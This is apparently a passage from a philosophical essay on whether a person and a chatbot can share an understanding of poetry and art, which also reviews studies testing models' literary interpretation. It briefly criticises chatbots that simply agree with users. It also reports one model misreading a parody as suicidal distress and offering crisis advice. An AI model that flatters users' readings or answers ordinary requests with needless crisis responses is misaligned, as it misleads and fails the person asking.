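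This seems a good description of what Ruth is doing. She is using the social skills she would use with a friend, and they help her with the chatbot in a way they wouldn't with a dictionary. But Strasser relaxes the conditions for acting together, and mutual understanding requires more. If only Ruth is committed to the conversation, they may still get through the poem together, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot understands her. Strasser says that she doesn't want to have conversations with language models.

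### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson said much less about experience. He asked how someone could understand a speaker whose language they didn't know, with no dictionary or bilingual helper. Suppose a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The interpreter can see that the speaker holds the sentence true. At the start she doesn't know what the speaker believes or what the sentence means, though she could work out either one from the other.

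Davidson's account of interpretation starts from the principle of charity, which Ludwig, in *Davidson and Wittgenstein*, divides into two parts. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the surroundings (correspondence), and she looks for the interpretation that makes the speaker as intelligible and rational as the evidence allows (coherence). If the speaker says "Gavagai" when a rabbit appears, she tentatively takes it to mean that there is a rabbit, and revises this if the speaker also says it of cats. She needs the first assumption because if the speaker could be wrong about almost everything, no utterance would be evidence for any meaning.

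But *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (Verheggen, 2017) describes a problem in identifying what the speaker is responding to. The chain of causes behind the utterance runs from the speaker's nerve endings out to the rabbit and back to the Big Bang. Davidson's solution is "triangulation", in which two creatures react to each other and to the same object. When two lionesses hunt a gazelle while watching each other, the causal chains behind their reactions meet at the gazelle, so we can say they are reacting to the gazelle.

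This doesn't yet settle whether "Gavagai" is about rabbits, furry things or four-legged things. The word can have one of these meanings only if using it correctly differs from merely thinking you have. Verheggen argues that someone who had never communicated with anyone could not draw this distinction, because she alone would decide whether her usage was correct. Two speakers can disagree about whether something is a rabbit and settle the matter in a way that isn't simply up to either of them. So only a creature that has talked with another about a world they share can have language or thoughts.

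The argument depends mainly on whether a creature can have the idea of being mistaken without other people. One may doubt that other people are needed. A castaway who had never met anyone could mistake a stick for a snake, walk closer and discover her mistake. Verheggen would reply that the castaway's expectation has been disappointed, but that nothing yet determines which of her reactions count as the same judgement about snakes.

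### What typing leaves out

Davidson applied these ideas to machines in "Turing's Test" (1990). Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that if people exchanging typed messages with a computer and a human could not tell which was which, there would be no good reason to deny that the computer thinks. Critics such as Searle reply that outward performance can't show what is going on inside. Davidson, by contrast, accepts judging a machine from outside, but he thinks the test hides too much of what can be observed from there.

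An interpreter needs to see the things a speaker is talking about. In Turing's test, the questioner sees only the machine's words, not how they connect with the things around it. She naturally reads the words as English, which amounts to assuming that the machine means by them what she would, and the test gives her no way to check this. The words might make sense to her only because the people who supplied them meant something, in which case she is understanding those people. If she could watch the machine deal with objects, for instance by asking for a book and seeing what it picks up, she would have the kind of evidence she uses with people.

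Davidson also thought that a thinker needs a past. In a thought experiment from 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical copy of Davidson. The Swampman greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. According to Davidson, it means nothing by its words, because it has never encountered the things they are supposed to be about. A robot built with perfect conversational habits would be in the same position on its first day, but it might come to mean something by its words after a few years of working with the things they refer to.

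These requirements count against a system that deals only in text and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, but less clearly against newer systems. Many language models can take in images, so Ruth could show one a shell on the beach and call it a conch, and the model might disagree. Both would then be reacting to each other and to the same object. If the system also acted on things and remembered what happened, it would begin to have the kind of history that Swampman lacks. Davidson would still require it to have the idea of being mistaken, but his argument doesn't require it to have a biological body.

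Ruth's conversation is unusually well suited to typing because a poem is made of words. If the chatbot misquotes Herbert, she can type the correct line, and both can then use it. The poem they share is present in the conversation, as a rabbit could never be, but the things it is about are still absent, including breath, prayer and a soul on pilgrimage.

Verheggen quotes Davidson as requiring a causal history "that traces back, directly or indirectly, to triangular experiences". A model's words may have such a history indirectly, because the model learned them from the writing of people who had triangulated with others. But Davidson was explaining how a person who learned their first words face to face can learn some words by way of others. A text-only model has only the indirect route, which depends on other people's experiences. Anyone who thinks that words can borrow their reference from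 a community will be more inclined to accept this indirect history as sufficient.

Davidson's requirements may be too demanding even for people. He held that having any thoughts takes a network of beliefs, desires and linguistic abilities, which makes the difference between thinking and not thinking dramatic. Strasser objects that infants and other animals appear to acquire the relevant abilities gradually. Davidson also explained the meaning of an utterance by what the speaker intends the hearer to take it to mean. Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, an article on Davidson and language models, suggests that people sometimes speak through automatisms, producing a sentence because it fits naturally with what came before. Speakers may find it hard to say whether they had a particular intention. If so, lacking a separate intention behind each sentence would not distinguish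 the chatbot from someone making small talk. Ruth's friend, however, can stop and say what she meant, and be held to it.

### A lion and a chatbot

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* that "if a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." He thought that words get their meaning from their place in a "form of life", the activities and reactions that a group of speakers share. He also claimed that communication requires agreement "not only in definitions but also (queer as this may sound) in judgments". If people defined a metre in the same way but never got the same results when they measured anything, they would not share a practice of measuring.

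Shortly before his remark about the lion, Wittgenstein describes arriving in a strange country with entirely strange traditions. A visitor may have mastered the language and still not understand the people.

A chatbot is something like the reverse of the lion, which people can't talk to but whose life they have some idea of, because lions get hungry, rest and defend their cubs. People can talk to a chatbot easily, but it has no such life. If it writes that it loves the last line of "Prayer (I)", Ruth knows what the sentence means. When a friend says this, she also knows what might follow, such as the friend knowing the line by heart or wanting it read at a funeral. She doesn't know what would follow from a chatbot's loving the line.

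Whether this obstacle applies to all machines depends on what counts as a form of life. Fuchs takes it to include being born and dying, which would exclude all machines. If it means taking part in shared activities, a machine could share some of it. Chatbots already take part in a few, such as marking essays and arguing about poems, but not in many of the activities that give a poem about prayer its meaning.

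It is also possible to exaggerate a language model's distance from us. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi has proposed that such a model builds a representational world of its own, separate from the one outside. It can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", for instance, but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, replies with an argument that Davidson originally made about human cultures:

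1. To find that a speaker's world was wholly different from ours, we would have to find that the speaker's language could not be translated into ours.
2. But we recognise something as a language only if we can translate a good deal of it.
3. So we could never have reason to believe that we had met a language belonging to a wholly different world.

Partial differences are easy to find, but we can recognize them only if we already agree about much else. If a chatbot says that Herbert was a sea captain, Ruth can tell that this is false because she takes the rest of the reply to be about the same Herbert. Denson concludes that language models deal with the only world there is, though indirectly and fallibly.

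The argument succeeds against the idea that machines have sealed-off worlds, but it does less to show that there is a second subject. Davidson's interpreter is charitable towards a speaker whose beliefs she is trying to discover. Denson accepts that we don't ordinarily think a language model believes anything, and traces its connection with the world to the beliefs of the many people who wrote its training text. In that case, Ruth shares a world with those people, and the chatbot gives her a way to reach it. Denson doesn't put models on a par with people either, and suggests that Martin Heidegger's description of animals as "poor in world" may suit machines better.

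### Belonging to a tradition

Gadamer gave history the role that Husserl gave the body. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he argues that nobody approaches a text or another person without prejudices, meaning judgements they hold before they start to judge. Prejudices can mislead, but without them nothing would make sense. A person's "horizon" is what they can see from where these prejudices place them. People can't step outside their horizons, but they can extend them. Larrauri Pertierra (2020), in *On Gadamerian Hermeneutics*, explains that this starts with recognising how one's own horizon differs from another. When two people reach a common understanding of the thing they are discussing, Gadamer calls this a "fusion of horizons".

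*Modelling Speech and Speakers* (Lazurca, 2022) points out that for both Gadamer and Davidson, a conversation has three essential parts: the two partners and what they are talking about. For Gadamer, we understand a statement by finding the question it answers. Ruth's chatbot first took Herbert's "something understood" to answer the question of what a reader finally learns about prayer, while Ruth took it to answer the question of what someone who prays is hoping for. If each came to see why the words could answer both questions, their horizons would have fused a little, without either having to choose between the two readings. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026), which applies Gadamer's ideas to generative AI, recommends keeping such ambiguities open.

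Pinell, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Speak Our Language?* (2024), uses Gadamer to argue that language models have not acquired natural language, despite their fluency. According to *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), Pinell's argument is that the models lack grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. Citing a lack of understanding begs the question, since whether the models understand is what is in dispute. Grounding may be a matter of degree, because a robot with cameras and hands has more contact with the world than a text-only chatbot. The points about community and tradition are more interesting, because a language model learned everything it can say about prayer, for example, from a community with a long tradition.

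In one sense, then, a model has prejudices, as Gadamer said every reader must. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) calls a model's training data a "distorted analogue" of the historical consciousness Gadamer described. The distortion comes partly from whose writing the data contain, and in which languages. But people inherit their traditions unevenly too. An English schoolchild is much more likely to come across Herbert's poems than those of the Persian poet Hafez.

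A deeper difference is that, for Gadamer, a tradition makes claims on the people who belong to it. He took the judge as a model, because a judge understands an old law by deciding what it requires in the case at hand. Ruth can read "Prayer (I)" and decide to pray, or decide that Herbert was deceiving himself, and she would have to live with either decision. A chatbot can explain both responses, and may do so better than Ruth, but it has no practice of prayer to take up or abandon. It does have other practices, such as advising people every day on how to read poems. In doing so it applies the tradition to new cases, and some of its readings will end up in essays that later readers and models learn from. Pinell's claim that models lack a tradition is therefore too strong. Their training gives them one and they help to pass it on, although they have little of the life in which much of it matters.

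### Whether both have to change

Gadamer says that in a real conversation the partners reach an understanding "in which we do not remain what we were". Lazurca finds the same idea in Davidson, who compared dialogue to a crucible in which people melt down and reshape their concepts. If mutual understanding has to change both parties, a chatbot whose weights stay the same seems unlikely to achieve it.

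But Gadamer also thought that people can converse with texts. Larrauri Pertierra notes that a text may change its reader without changing itself, as Herbert's poem may change Ruth. A chatbot falls between the poem and a friend. Its replies depend on what Ruth has said, so in that respect it changes during the conversation, though it may lose the change afterwards.

Davidson thinks a temporary change is enough. In Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Her hearers start with one theory of what her words mean and quickly adopt another for the occasion. Communication succeeds if this "passing theory" matches the one she intends them to use, and they can forget it the next day. Language models are good at working out what a speaker meant by slips like this. Lacking lasting memory therefore doesn't stop a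 model from understanding a remark, but it does make it harder to understand a person, because a person's remarks make sense partly in light of earlier ones.

How the change happens matters more than how long it lasts. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), Monti applies Jürgen Habermas's view that people in discussion should be ready to change course in response to reasons. Monti argues that a chatbot adapts to what people type without reorienting itself in this way, so it influences their thinking while they have no corresponding influence on it. This seems right about a chatbot that just gives way. If Ruth insisted that Herbert's "Engine" was a locomotive and the chatbot agreed, it would have changed its answer without understanding anything. If it replied that Herbert died in 1633, long before there were locomotives, but accepted her reading of the ending because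 the earlier phrases support it, Monti's objection would be much harder to maintain.

Mutual understanding also doesn't require both partners to change every time. Two old friends who already see the poem alike can understand each other well without either changing their mind, as long as each is able to when the other notices something in the poem that they missed.

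## What does it take to share an understanding of a work of art?

Ruth is inclined to count it in her chatbot's favour that it put her reading of Herbert's last words into new words, but restating may be the wrong test for a poem. In section 531 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein points out that we talk about understanding a sentence in two ways. Often we mean grasping a thought that another sentence could express just as well. If a sign reads "No entry" and Ruth tells a friend "You can't go in there", the friend has missed nothing. But we also talk about understanding something "that is expressed only by these words in these positions". Wittgenstein's example is a poem, which he compares to a musical theme that no other theme could replace.

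One of Herbert's phrases for prayer is "The six-daies world transposing in an houre". God made the world in six days, so a fair paraphrase would be "changing the whole of creation within an hour". But Dolven points out that "transposing" can also mean moving a melody into another key, and Herbert's next line calls prayer "A kinde of tune, which all things heare and fear". Someone who has read only the paraphrase can't see why a tune comes next. The hour, too, may be either the hour of Christ's suffering, since the line before ends with the spear that pierced his side, or an hour that someone spends praying.

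Dolven finds links like this throughout the poem, as if the speaker kept hearing what he had just said and answering it. A "plummet" is a weight on a line for measuring depth, but the word also suggests a fall. In the lines that follow, prayer becomes a weapon aimed at heaven, perhaps because the speaker has remembered how far humans fell. After the tune, the mood softens. In "Heaven in ordinarie, man well drest", heaven dresses down and man dresses up, and they meet almost as equals. If we replaced Herbert's words with near-synonyms, each phrase might still make sense, but many of the links between the phrases would disappear.

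This is compatible with Dolven's own view that someone who understands a thing can keep translating it, because a translation can help a person understand a line without replacing it. Ruth can explain in ordinary English why Herbert needed "transposing" and not "changing", and nobody would want her explanation in place of the line. So people can still show in words the kind of understanding that Wittgenstein associates with poems, but they show it less by paraphrasing than by noticing what each paraphrase leaves out.

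### Getting someone else to see it

In "Critical Communication" (1949), the philosopher Arnold Isenberg asked how a critic's words can help anyone appreciate a work. One of his examples is a critic who draws attention to a "wavelike contour" in El Greco's painting *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The critic is not applying a general rule, such as that wavelike contours make paintings better. It would be absurd to judge a work by its resemblance to earlier ones when the point of making it was to do something new.
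2. So the critic must be trying to tell us about this contour in particular. But the words fit countless others. They tell us that the critic doesn't mean a colour or a straight line, and not much more.
3. Someone looking at the painting can use the words as directions. They narrow down the ways of looking at it until the viewer picks out the contour that the critic had in mind.
4. The painting then supplies what the words could not, and the critic has succeeded when both people see it alike. Isenberg calls this "sameness of vision".

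Ruth's chatbot can give directions. If it tells her to listen for the music in "transposing", she may hear the line differently from then on. But a signpost can also lead walkers to a view without seeing anything itself. Ruth's new way of hearing the line is evidence that the directions were good, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot hears the line in any way at all.

In *Aesthetic Communication*, Page argues that critics do more than give directions. Page's example is the art historian T. J. Clark on Poussin's *Landscape with a Man Killed by a Snake*. In a dark corner of the painting, a snake is devouring a corpse. A man runs from the sight but can't take his eyes off it, and a woman on the path, in full light, stretches out her arms. Clark says that the painting's balance centres on this woman, whose "beckoning lightness" enables it to accommodate nature's darkness. We could look where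 he tells us to and still miss this balance, because it is partly a balance of ideas. Clark thinks the painting is about how much death and terror nature can contain and still be something people value. He explains this in words, so Page concludes, more optimistically than Isenberg, that critics can use language to specify what is distinctive about a work.

Page is less optimistic about readers who have never seen the painting. If a party host says that every beer is in the bucket, nobody thinks of all the beer in the world, and it hardly matters whether a guest takes "every beer" to mean all the beer in the flat or all the beer for the party. Clark's sentence is harder to interpret, because he uses familiar words figuratively to say something precise, and relies on everything else he thinks about the painting. Someone who has only the sentence has to guess whether the woman's lightness cancels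 the darkness, makes up for it or just exists alongside it. Page concludes that this kind of communication *typically* fails unless the reader knows the work, which allows for the occasional good guess.

Page thinks a reader has understood Clark if they can share his view of the painting to some extent, experience the painting as balanced in the way he describes, and paraphrase and elaborate on what he said. In people, these abilities tend to go together, so a good paraphrase is evidence of the rest. A chatbot could easily have only some of them, since it might paraphrase Clark very well without ever having had the painting as input. Ruth therefore needs to know how much it matters whether her partner has encountered the work.

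### Judging and explaining at second hand

If a friend tells Ruth that a painting is in Madrid, she can believe it and tell other people. But if the friend tells her that the painting is beautiful, she will probably say only that she has heard it is. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called the idea behind this the acquaintance principle. He wrote that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects".

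Hopkins (2006), in *How to Form Aesthetic Belief*, points out that the principle could mean two things. If it is a norm of *availability*, Ruth cannot get knowledge of the painting's beauty from her friend at all. If it is a norm of *use*, a reliable friend does make the knowledge available, but Ruth would break a rule about aesthetic belief by forming her opinion that way.

Suppose a chatbot has learned from critics that a painting is beautiful but has never had the painting as input. If the principle is about availability, the chatbot doesn't know that the painting is beautiful, even if every critic was right. If it is about use, the critics may have made that knowledge available, and the chatbot's mistake in giving its own verdict is more like speaking out of turn. Either way, the principle is about judging a work, which is different from understanding it. A visitor who sees Poussin's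 landscape can correctly judge it beautiful without knowing why the snake is there.

In *Testimony, Understanding, and Art Criticism*, Hazlett argues that we can get understanding from other people, which many philosophers have denied even if we can learn facts that way. Suppose the gauges in your car go dead and a mechanic tells you that the ignition switch is bad. You now know the cause, but you may not understand how a switch could have this effect. The mechanic then shows you that the switch activates the car's electrical systems, that a wire connects it to the gauges, and that turning the key no longer moves the mechanism. Now you understand why the gauges are dead, but you still depend on the mechanic, because you would drop the explanation if the mechanic turned out to be an impostor.

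Hazlett thinks critics can pass on understanding in the same way. The film critic Roger Ebert explained the suspense in Steven Spielberg's *Jaws* by pointing out that we don't see the shark for most of the film. He cited Alfred Hitchcock's remark that a bomb under a table causes surprise if it explodes and suspense if it doesn't. A filmgoer who accepts this explanation because Ebert is an expert can come to understand why *Jaws* is suspenseful.

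Hazlett's filmgoer has seen *Jaws*, but Hazlett leaves open whether someone who hasn't could understand its suspense. A system trained only on reviews might be able to, because it could apply Ebert's explanation to new cases, such as by predicting that the film would have been less suspenseful if the shark had appeared in every scene. Hazlett also holds that calling a film suspenseful means that suspense is the right response to it, not just that most people feel it. We can often work out that a response is right without having it ourselves, as a judge can find that a defendant's fear was reasonable without being afraid.

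But such a system couldn't check what Ebert said. If he had misremembered how often the shark appears, it would repeat his mistake unless another reviewer had corrected it. Hazlett also says explicitly that he is discussing why a work has a particular quality, not what it takes to understand the work as a whole. Someone could understand why *Jaws* is suspenseful but understand very little else about it.

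### What a system has in front of it

A poem is the easiest work for a chatbot to become acquainted with. Any accurate copy of "Prayer (I)" is the poem itself, and Ruth pasted in all of it. The chatbot's lack of eyes doesn't seem to matter. Hopkins notes that experiencing literature can't simply mean perceiving it, because someone could compose a poem in their head and later enjoy remembering it.

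Sound is more of a problem, since tokens don't directly record it. Ruth can hear that Herbert rhymes "bloud" with "understood", while a model may only know that he does. Schutz would also object that the model doesn't follow the poem as it unfolds in time.

A system that has only a description of a painting is limited to what someone chose to mention. The philosopher Frank Sibley worried that descriptions are always too general. As Page explains his view, a line is graceful because of the exact way it curves, not just because it is curved, and it may be impossible to put that exact way into words. A description can still be worth having. Page imagines a grandfather telling his granddaughter about the beauty of Dresden before the Second World War, with no photographs to show her. She won't learn exactly what he found beautiful, but she may get a rough idea of the city's character. A text-only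 chatbot that has read about Poussin is in much the same position as the granddaughter.

A model that can process images can do better. Hopkins argues that we should allow people to judge many things from pictures, because with a picture we can see for ourselves whether something is beautiful, rather than taking a friend's word for it. He thinks that reproductions lose much of Cézanne's intensity but perfectly preserve the blandness of Edward Hopper. Similarly, a system that can process sound may be able to judge a piece of music from a recording, but a review of the concert is only another description. A handful of stills from a film would leave out the timing, which is most of what makes a scene suspenseful.

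In each case, it matters whether the system can check a claim against the work. If Ruth says that the woman in Poussin's painting has her arms folded, a model with a good image of the painting can find out that Ruth is wrong, but a model with only Clark's sentence can't, unless it has read another description that mentions the woman's arms. With famous works, it can be hard to tell whether a model is using the image or remembering the criticism, which complicates experiments on how well models interpret art.

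A system that can check every claim might still be unable to savour a work's beauty, which we ordinarily count as part of being acquainted with the work. Hopkins says that a picture of the Taj Mahal lets us savour its beauty as well as judge it, but he suspects that people sometimes judge without savouring. When we choose clothes or plan a room's decoration, we often picture the result and judge correctly that it will look good. Hopkins thinks we may only be imagining that we enjoy the room's beauty at that point, rather than actually enjoying it. If so, the idea of a system that judges works well without savouring any of them is coherent.

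### Using words without experiencing them

In the 1940s Wittgenstein imagined people with a similar deficit in their experience of language. He started with pictures like the duck-rabbit, a drawing that can look like either animal. Someone who has seen only the duck may suddenly see the rabbit, though the drawing hasn't changed. Goldstein, in *What does 'Experiencing Meaning' Mean?*, explains that we can have similar experiences with words. If you say "tree" ten times in a row, it seems to lose its meaning. Wittgenstein called people who never have such experiences "meaning-blind". They know what words mean and use them correctly. If you told them to send someone to the bank, and said you meant the river bank, they would understand. But if you asked them to say the word "bank" and mean a river bank by it, they wouldn't know what you wanted.

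Goldstein gives an example from the television comedy *Cheers*. Some characters suspect that Woody, a dim barman, is a spy. Diane asks whether he is a plant, and Carla replies, "Only from the neck up." A meaning-blind viewer would know both senses of "plant" and could explain the joke, but would never feel the jolt of one sense replacing the other. Goldstein compares such people to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who has seen only black and white.

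Herbert's last words can produce a jolt of this kind. Dolven mentions that "something understood" could also mean that prayer goes without saying. Grammarians, too, call a missing word "understood", and Herbert's poem has no main verb, so the reader has to supply an "is" after "Prayer". If Ruth first noticed this sense on reaching the end, the whole poem might suddenly sound different to her. A meaning-blind reader could list the sense and explain how it fits, but the poem would sound the same as before.

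It is surprisingly hard to say what a meaning-blind reader would get wrong. They might read the poem aloud badly, and Wittgenstein thought it would be no use telling them to hear a word in a certain way so that they would say the sentence properly. They might also fail to notice bad verse. Goldstein quotes the couplet "They raced across the veldt / As fast as they could pelt", in which every word makes sense but the effect is ridiculous. But a meaning-blind reader could learn from other people's laughter which verses are ridiculous, and with enough examples might be right about new ones. Language models have had an enormous number of examples. A reader like this might end up making no mistakes about the poem, and the only thing they couldn't truthfully say would be that a line had struck them.

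Scholars disagree about how much Wittgenstein thought the meaning-blind would be missing. *Wittgenstein on Aspect Blindness and Meaning Blindness* (Nachtomy and Blank, 2015) describes several readings. Joachim Schulte thinks the meaning-blind lack only refined aesthetic abilities, such as following Schumann's instruction to play a passage "as if from far away". Eddy Zemach thinks they lack the particular feel that every familiar word has. Nachtomy and Blank believe the deficit would be much more fundamental, because we need to see things *as* something in order to form concepts and follow rules. Someone who couldn't see a mark as an arrow, for instance, couldn't use it to find the way. Nachtomy and Blank admit that Wittgenstein's texts don't settle the matter.

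On Schulte's view, a fluent chatbot could easily be meaning-blind. But if Nachtomy and Blank are right that a meaning-blind person could not be fluent, then a fluent chatbot either can see things as something or uses language without that ability. A chatbot's internal representation of "bank" depends on the context, which is a little like taking the word in one sense, but this does not show that the chatbot experiences anything when the context changes.

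There are also reasons to be cautious about calling chatbots meaning-blind. Goldstein notes that Wittgenstein seems to have stopped using the term by 1949, probably because it explained so little. Nobody had met a meaning-blind person, and all anyone knew about such people was that they lacked the experience in question. Calling a chatbot meaning-blind likewise assumes, without evidence, that it lacks the experience. Wittgenstein's imaginary people could also see, hear and feel pain like anyone else, so if a chatbot has no experiences at all, it is very different from them.

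Wittgenstein, too, denies that understanding music is a sensation or a sum of sensations, in remarks that Goldstein reproduces. Someone who has understood a tune may talk about it, play it or compare it with others, and we might need to describe a whole culture to explain what expressive playing is. So a meaning-blind reader might understand "Prayer (I)" well, in the sense of grasping how its parts fit together, and Ruth could have a compatible understanding of it. But she couldn't share with that reader what it was like when the last word changed for her. If she most wanted to share that experience, a compatible understanding of the poem will seem a poor substitute.

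### Whether the partners should hope to agree

In a story David Hume took from *Don Quixote*, two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from the same barrel. One detects a hint of iron and the other a hint of leather, and everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an iron key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Hume took the key as proof that both men had good taste. The philosopher Stanley Cavell thought this was the wrong model for criticism, and wrote that a critic is vindicated by "getting us to taste it there".

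*The Hope of Agreement* (Hansen and Adams, 2023) defends Cavell's view that people who talk about art hope to agree, though they needn't expect to. If you say that a pianist plays beautifully, and a friend objects that the performance had no structure, "Well, I liked it" is a feeble answer, though it would be a perfectly good one if you were discussing whether a wine is pleasant. Cavell also wrote that "it matters that others know what I see," because if I can't get it across, I may begin to doubt that I saw anything.

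Riggle, in *Can't Kill the Vibe*, replies that people can talk well about art without hoping to agree. The film critics Gene Siskel and Roger Ebert argued about David Lynch's *Blue Velvet* on television, did not reach agreement and didn't seem to mind. Riggle thinks the point of such conversations is to support each other in developing our own ways of valuing things, which he calls "vibing". He objects that an unrealised hope is to that extent a disappointment, whereas a conversation that ends in disagreement needn't be disappointing at all. This is true of many conversations, but Ruth could be a little sorry that a friend never heard the poem as she does and still be very glad they talked about it.

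Hansen and Adams worry that without the hope of agreement, people would treat each other as a hotel concierge treats guests, finding out what they like and keeping them happy. Riggle also rejects this way of relating, because the kind of conversation Riggle describes must involve both people's tastes, and a concierge's own taste plays no part in serving guests.

A chatbot that tends to agree with its user is much like the concierge, so neither side in this dispute should want it as a partner. On Cavell's view, Ruth wants someone else to hear what she hears in Herbert's last words, partly to reassure herself that it is there. If the chatbot would have accepted any reading she gave it, its agreement can't reassure her. On Riggle's view, a partner who simply takes on her tastes has no tastes of its own to offer in return.

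The two views suggest different improvements. Riggle's ideal partner would need tastes of its own, which he thinks people develop by choosing to return to some things and not others. He kept listening to the band Guided By Voices, for example, and not to R.E.M., though he thinks both are good. Developers could train a chatbot to say that it prefers John Donne to Herbert, but it would not have developed that taste by going back to Donne. Cavell's ideal partner would need to give Ruth reasons for its reading of the ending and defend that reading until she gave it a reason to change its mind. A chatbot could do this in a single conversation, and Ruth could check each of its reasons against the poem.

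## How well do AI systems interpret works of art and literature?

Ruth's chatbot may only be repeating what critics have written about "Prayer (I)", and researchers who test how well AI systems interpret literature have the same problem with any famous work. One way to avoid this is to use an unpublished work and ask the person who made it whether the system has understood it.

### Asking the person who made it

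In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked three language models, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, to summarise 25 short stories in about 400 words each. Nine experienced writers supplied the stories, none of which had appeared online, and rated the summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4 on several points, including accuracy and analysis. A 4 for analysis meant the summary touched on some of the themes, feelings or interpretation that the writer had hoped to communicate.

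GPT-4 got this top mark for 56% of its summaries, Claude 2.1 for 43% and Llama 2 for 20%. The models had no published commentary on the stories to draw on. The rating also comes close to measuring a shared view of the work, since the writers compared each summary with what they had meant. But the rating was generous, because when seven of the writers later marked errors in the summaries, they found an average of more than one unsupported piece of analysis in those with the top mark.

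Many of the mistakes involved subtext, which is what a text implies without stating it. One story's narrator says, "The cold settled into me", which is meant to imply that the narrator has died on a mountain. In the summary, the narrator decides to stay at the summit. Another narrator claims to want a "small, normal life", then says that a girl he has met is just like him and loves travelling. GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life, taking the narrator's claim at face value although the story gives us reason to doubt him. All three models scored lower on stories with unreliable narrators, though there were only ten such stories and GPT-4's average fell only from 3.45 to 3.28.

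Melanie Subbiah, the lead author, told Columbia Engineering that getting a reliable analysis from even the best model was "essentially a coin flip". These models are now long out of date. The method has lasted better, but one writer's comment that a summary "did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done" suggests a problem with it. A test of whether a model recovered the writer's intentions would give it no credit for finding something good in a story that the writer never intended.

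In *Poller* (2026), five poets scored a model's understanding of their own poems from 0 to 100, and it got more than 76 on eight dimensions. The study asked the poets because a poet's intention provides a fixed standard, while readers' interpretations vary. Living poets usually have less criticism written about them than Herbert does, so there was probably less for the model to have memorized. But a score of 76 is hard to judge without knowing what a poet's friends or editor would have got.

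Artists have also judged AI systems' imitations of their work, which can expose a misunderstanding that a description might hide. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), the painter Ion Grigorescu complained that ChatGPT had missed the idea behind his painting *Măriuca*, that the picture should not look finished. He said ChatGPT had followed this idea in the bed cover but overfilled the rest. The artists gave ChatGPT's imitations a mean grade of only 3.58 for how well they recognised their own style in them. In *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026), the mean grade for Gemini's imitations was 4.99. But an imitation also tests skill at making pictures, and someone could understand why Grigorescu left his painting bare without being able to paint one like it.

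Sometimes there is a record of what an author set out to do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) collected commissioned texts with the question each was written to answer, and tested whether models could identify that question among plausible alternatives. Current models did better than people. The task fits Gadamer's view, which ties understanding to finding such questions. But a commissioned text normally sticks to its question, which makes the question easier to recover. This may be harder with a poem like "Prayer (I)", which nobody commissioned and whose last two words seem to answer at least two questions.

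### Answers written by experts

Researchers who test models on older works usually compare the models' answers with an expert's, since they can't ask the writer. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) put 236 questions about language, logic and literature to 17 models. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the questions and an ideal answer to each, and six of these experts graded the models' answers 0, 1 or 2. Claude Fable 5 earned 72.3% of the available marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%.

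These three models were better at logic than at literature. Graders gave them full credit on 73.3% of the questions that called for logic skills, and on 52.5% of the questions in the group that included literary analysis.

One question is how Othello's lines to Desdemona, "Excellent wretch! Perdition catch my soul, / But I do love thee", demonstrate his jealous suspicions. They don't, because he has none at this point in the play. "Wretch" was a term of endearment, as Samuel Johnson pointed out in the eighteenth century. A model or a student could answer correctly by remembering Johnson's explanation.

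Memory was much less useful for another question, which presented a Hamlet soliloquy rewritten in the style of an AI chatbot. The models had to explain how the new style changed its meaning and turned it into a parody. All 17 scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice. Foster and colleagues found that models often gave a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the actual words. However, this was only one question, and every model may have scored zero partly because the question didn't make clear what the grader wanted.

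The grades measure how fully a model covered the points an expert thought necessary. A model that said something true and interesting about *Othello* would have lost marks if it left those points out. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that about 50 of the ideal answers were only examples of a good answer, which left more to the graders' judgement. Only one person graded each answer, so we don't know how often two scholars would have agreed. The graders could also see which model had written each answer. No people took the test, so we can't say whether a literature student would beat 72.3%.

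### Passing for a critic

In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts*, Arita, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written art criticism without ideal answers to compare it with. They showed visitors to a science festival in Japan five paintings, each with one critique by an expert and one by a system based on GPT-4o, and asked which critique the human had written. The 60 visitors whose responses counted were right 51.4% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing.

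One painting, Goya's *The Family of Carlos IV*, brought the average down. Its human critique was a one-line joke, often attributed to the French writer Théophile Gautier, that compares the picture to one of a corner grocer who has won the lottery. Most visitors attributed the critique to a machine because they thought a person would not misread a royal portrait so badly. Without this painting, visitors were right 56.3% of the time.

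To keep the system from repeating what critics had already written, the researchers used only paintings whose title or artist GPT-4o had failed to identify. This helps, though a model may still have learned something about a painting it can't name. The system could also draw on summaries of fifteen theories of criticism, which indicated the sort of thing critics say.

A more serious limitation is that the visitors judged which critique sounded human, which they could do without considering whether either was insightful. The study also didn't test whether they had come to see the painting as the critic did. The researchers had made the two kinds of critique more alike. They replaced any AI critique that contained obvious errors, and used GPT-4o to shorten the experts' essays and remove facts that nobody could learn by looking at the painting. This kept visitors from relying on superficial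 clues, but it also removed some of the system's mistakes and much of the experts' knowledge.

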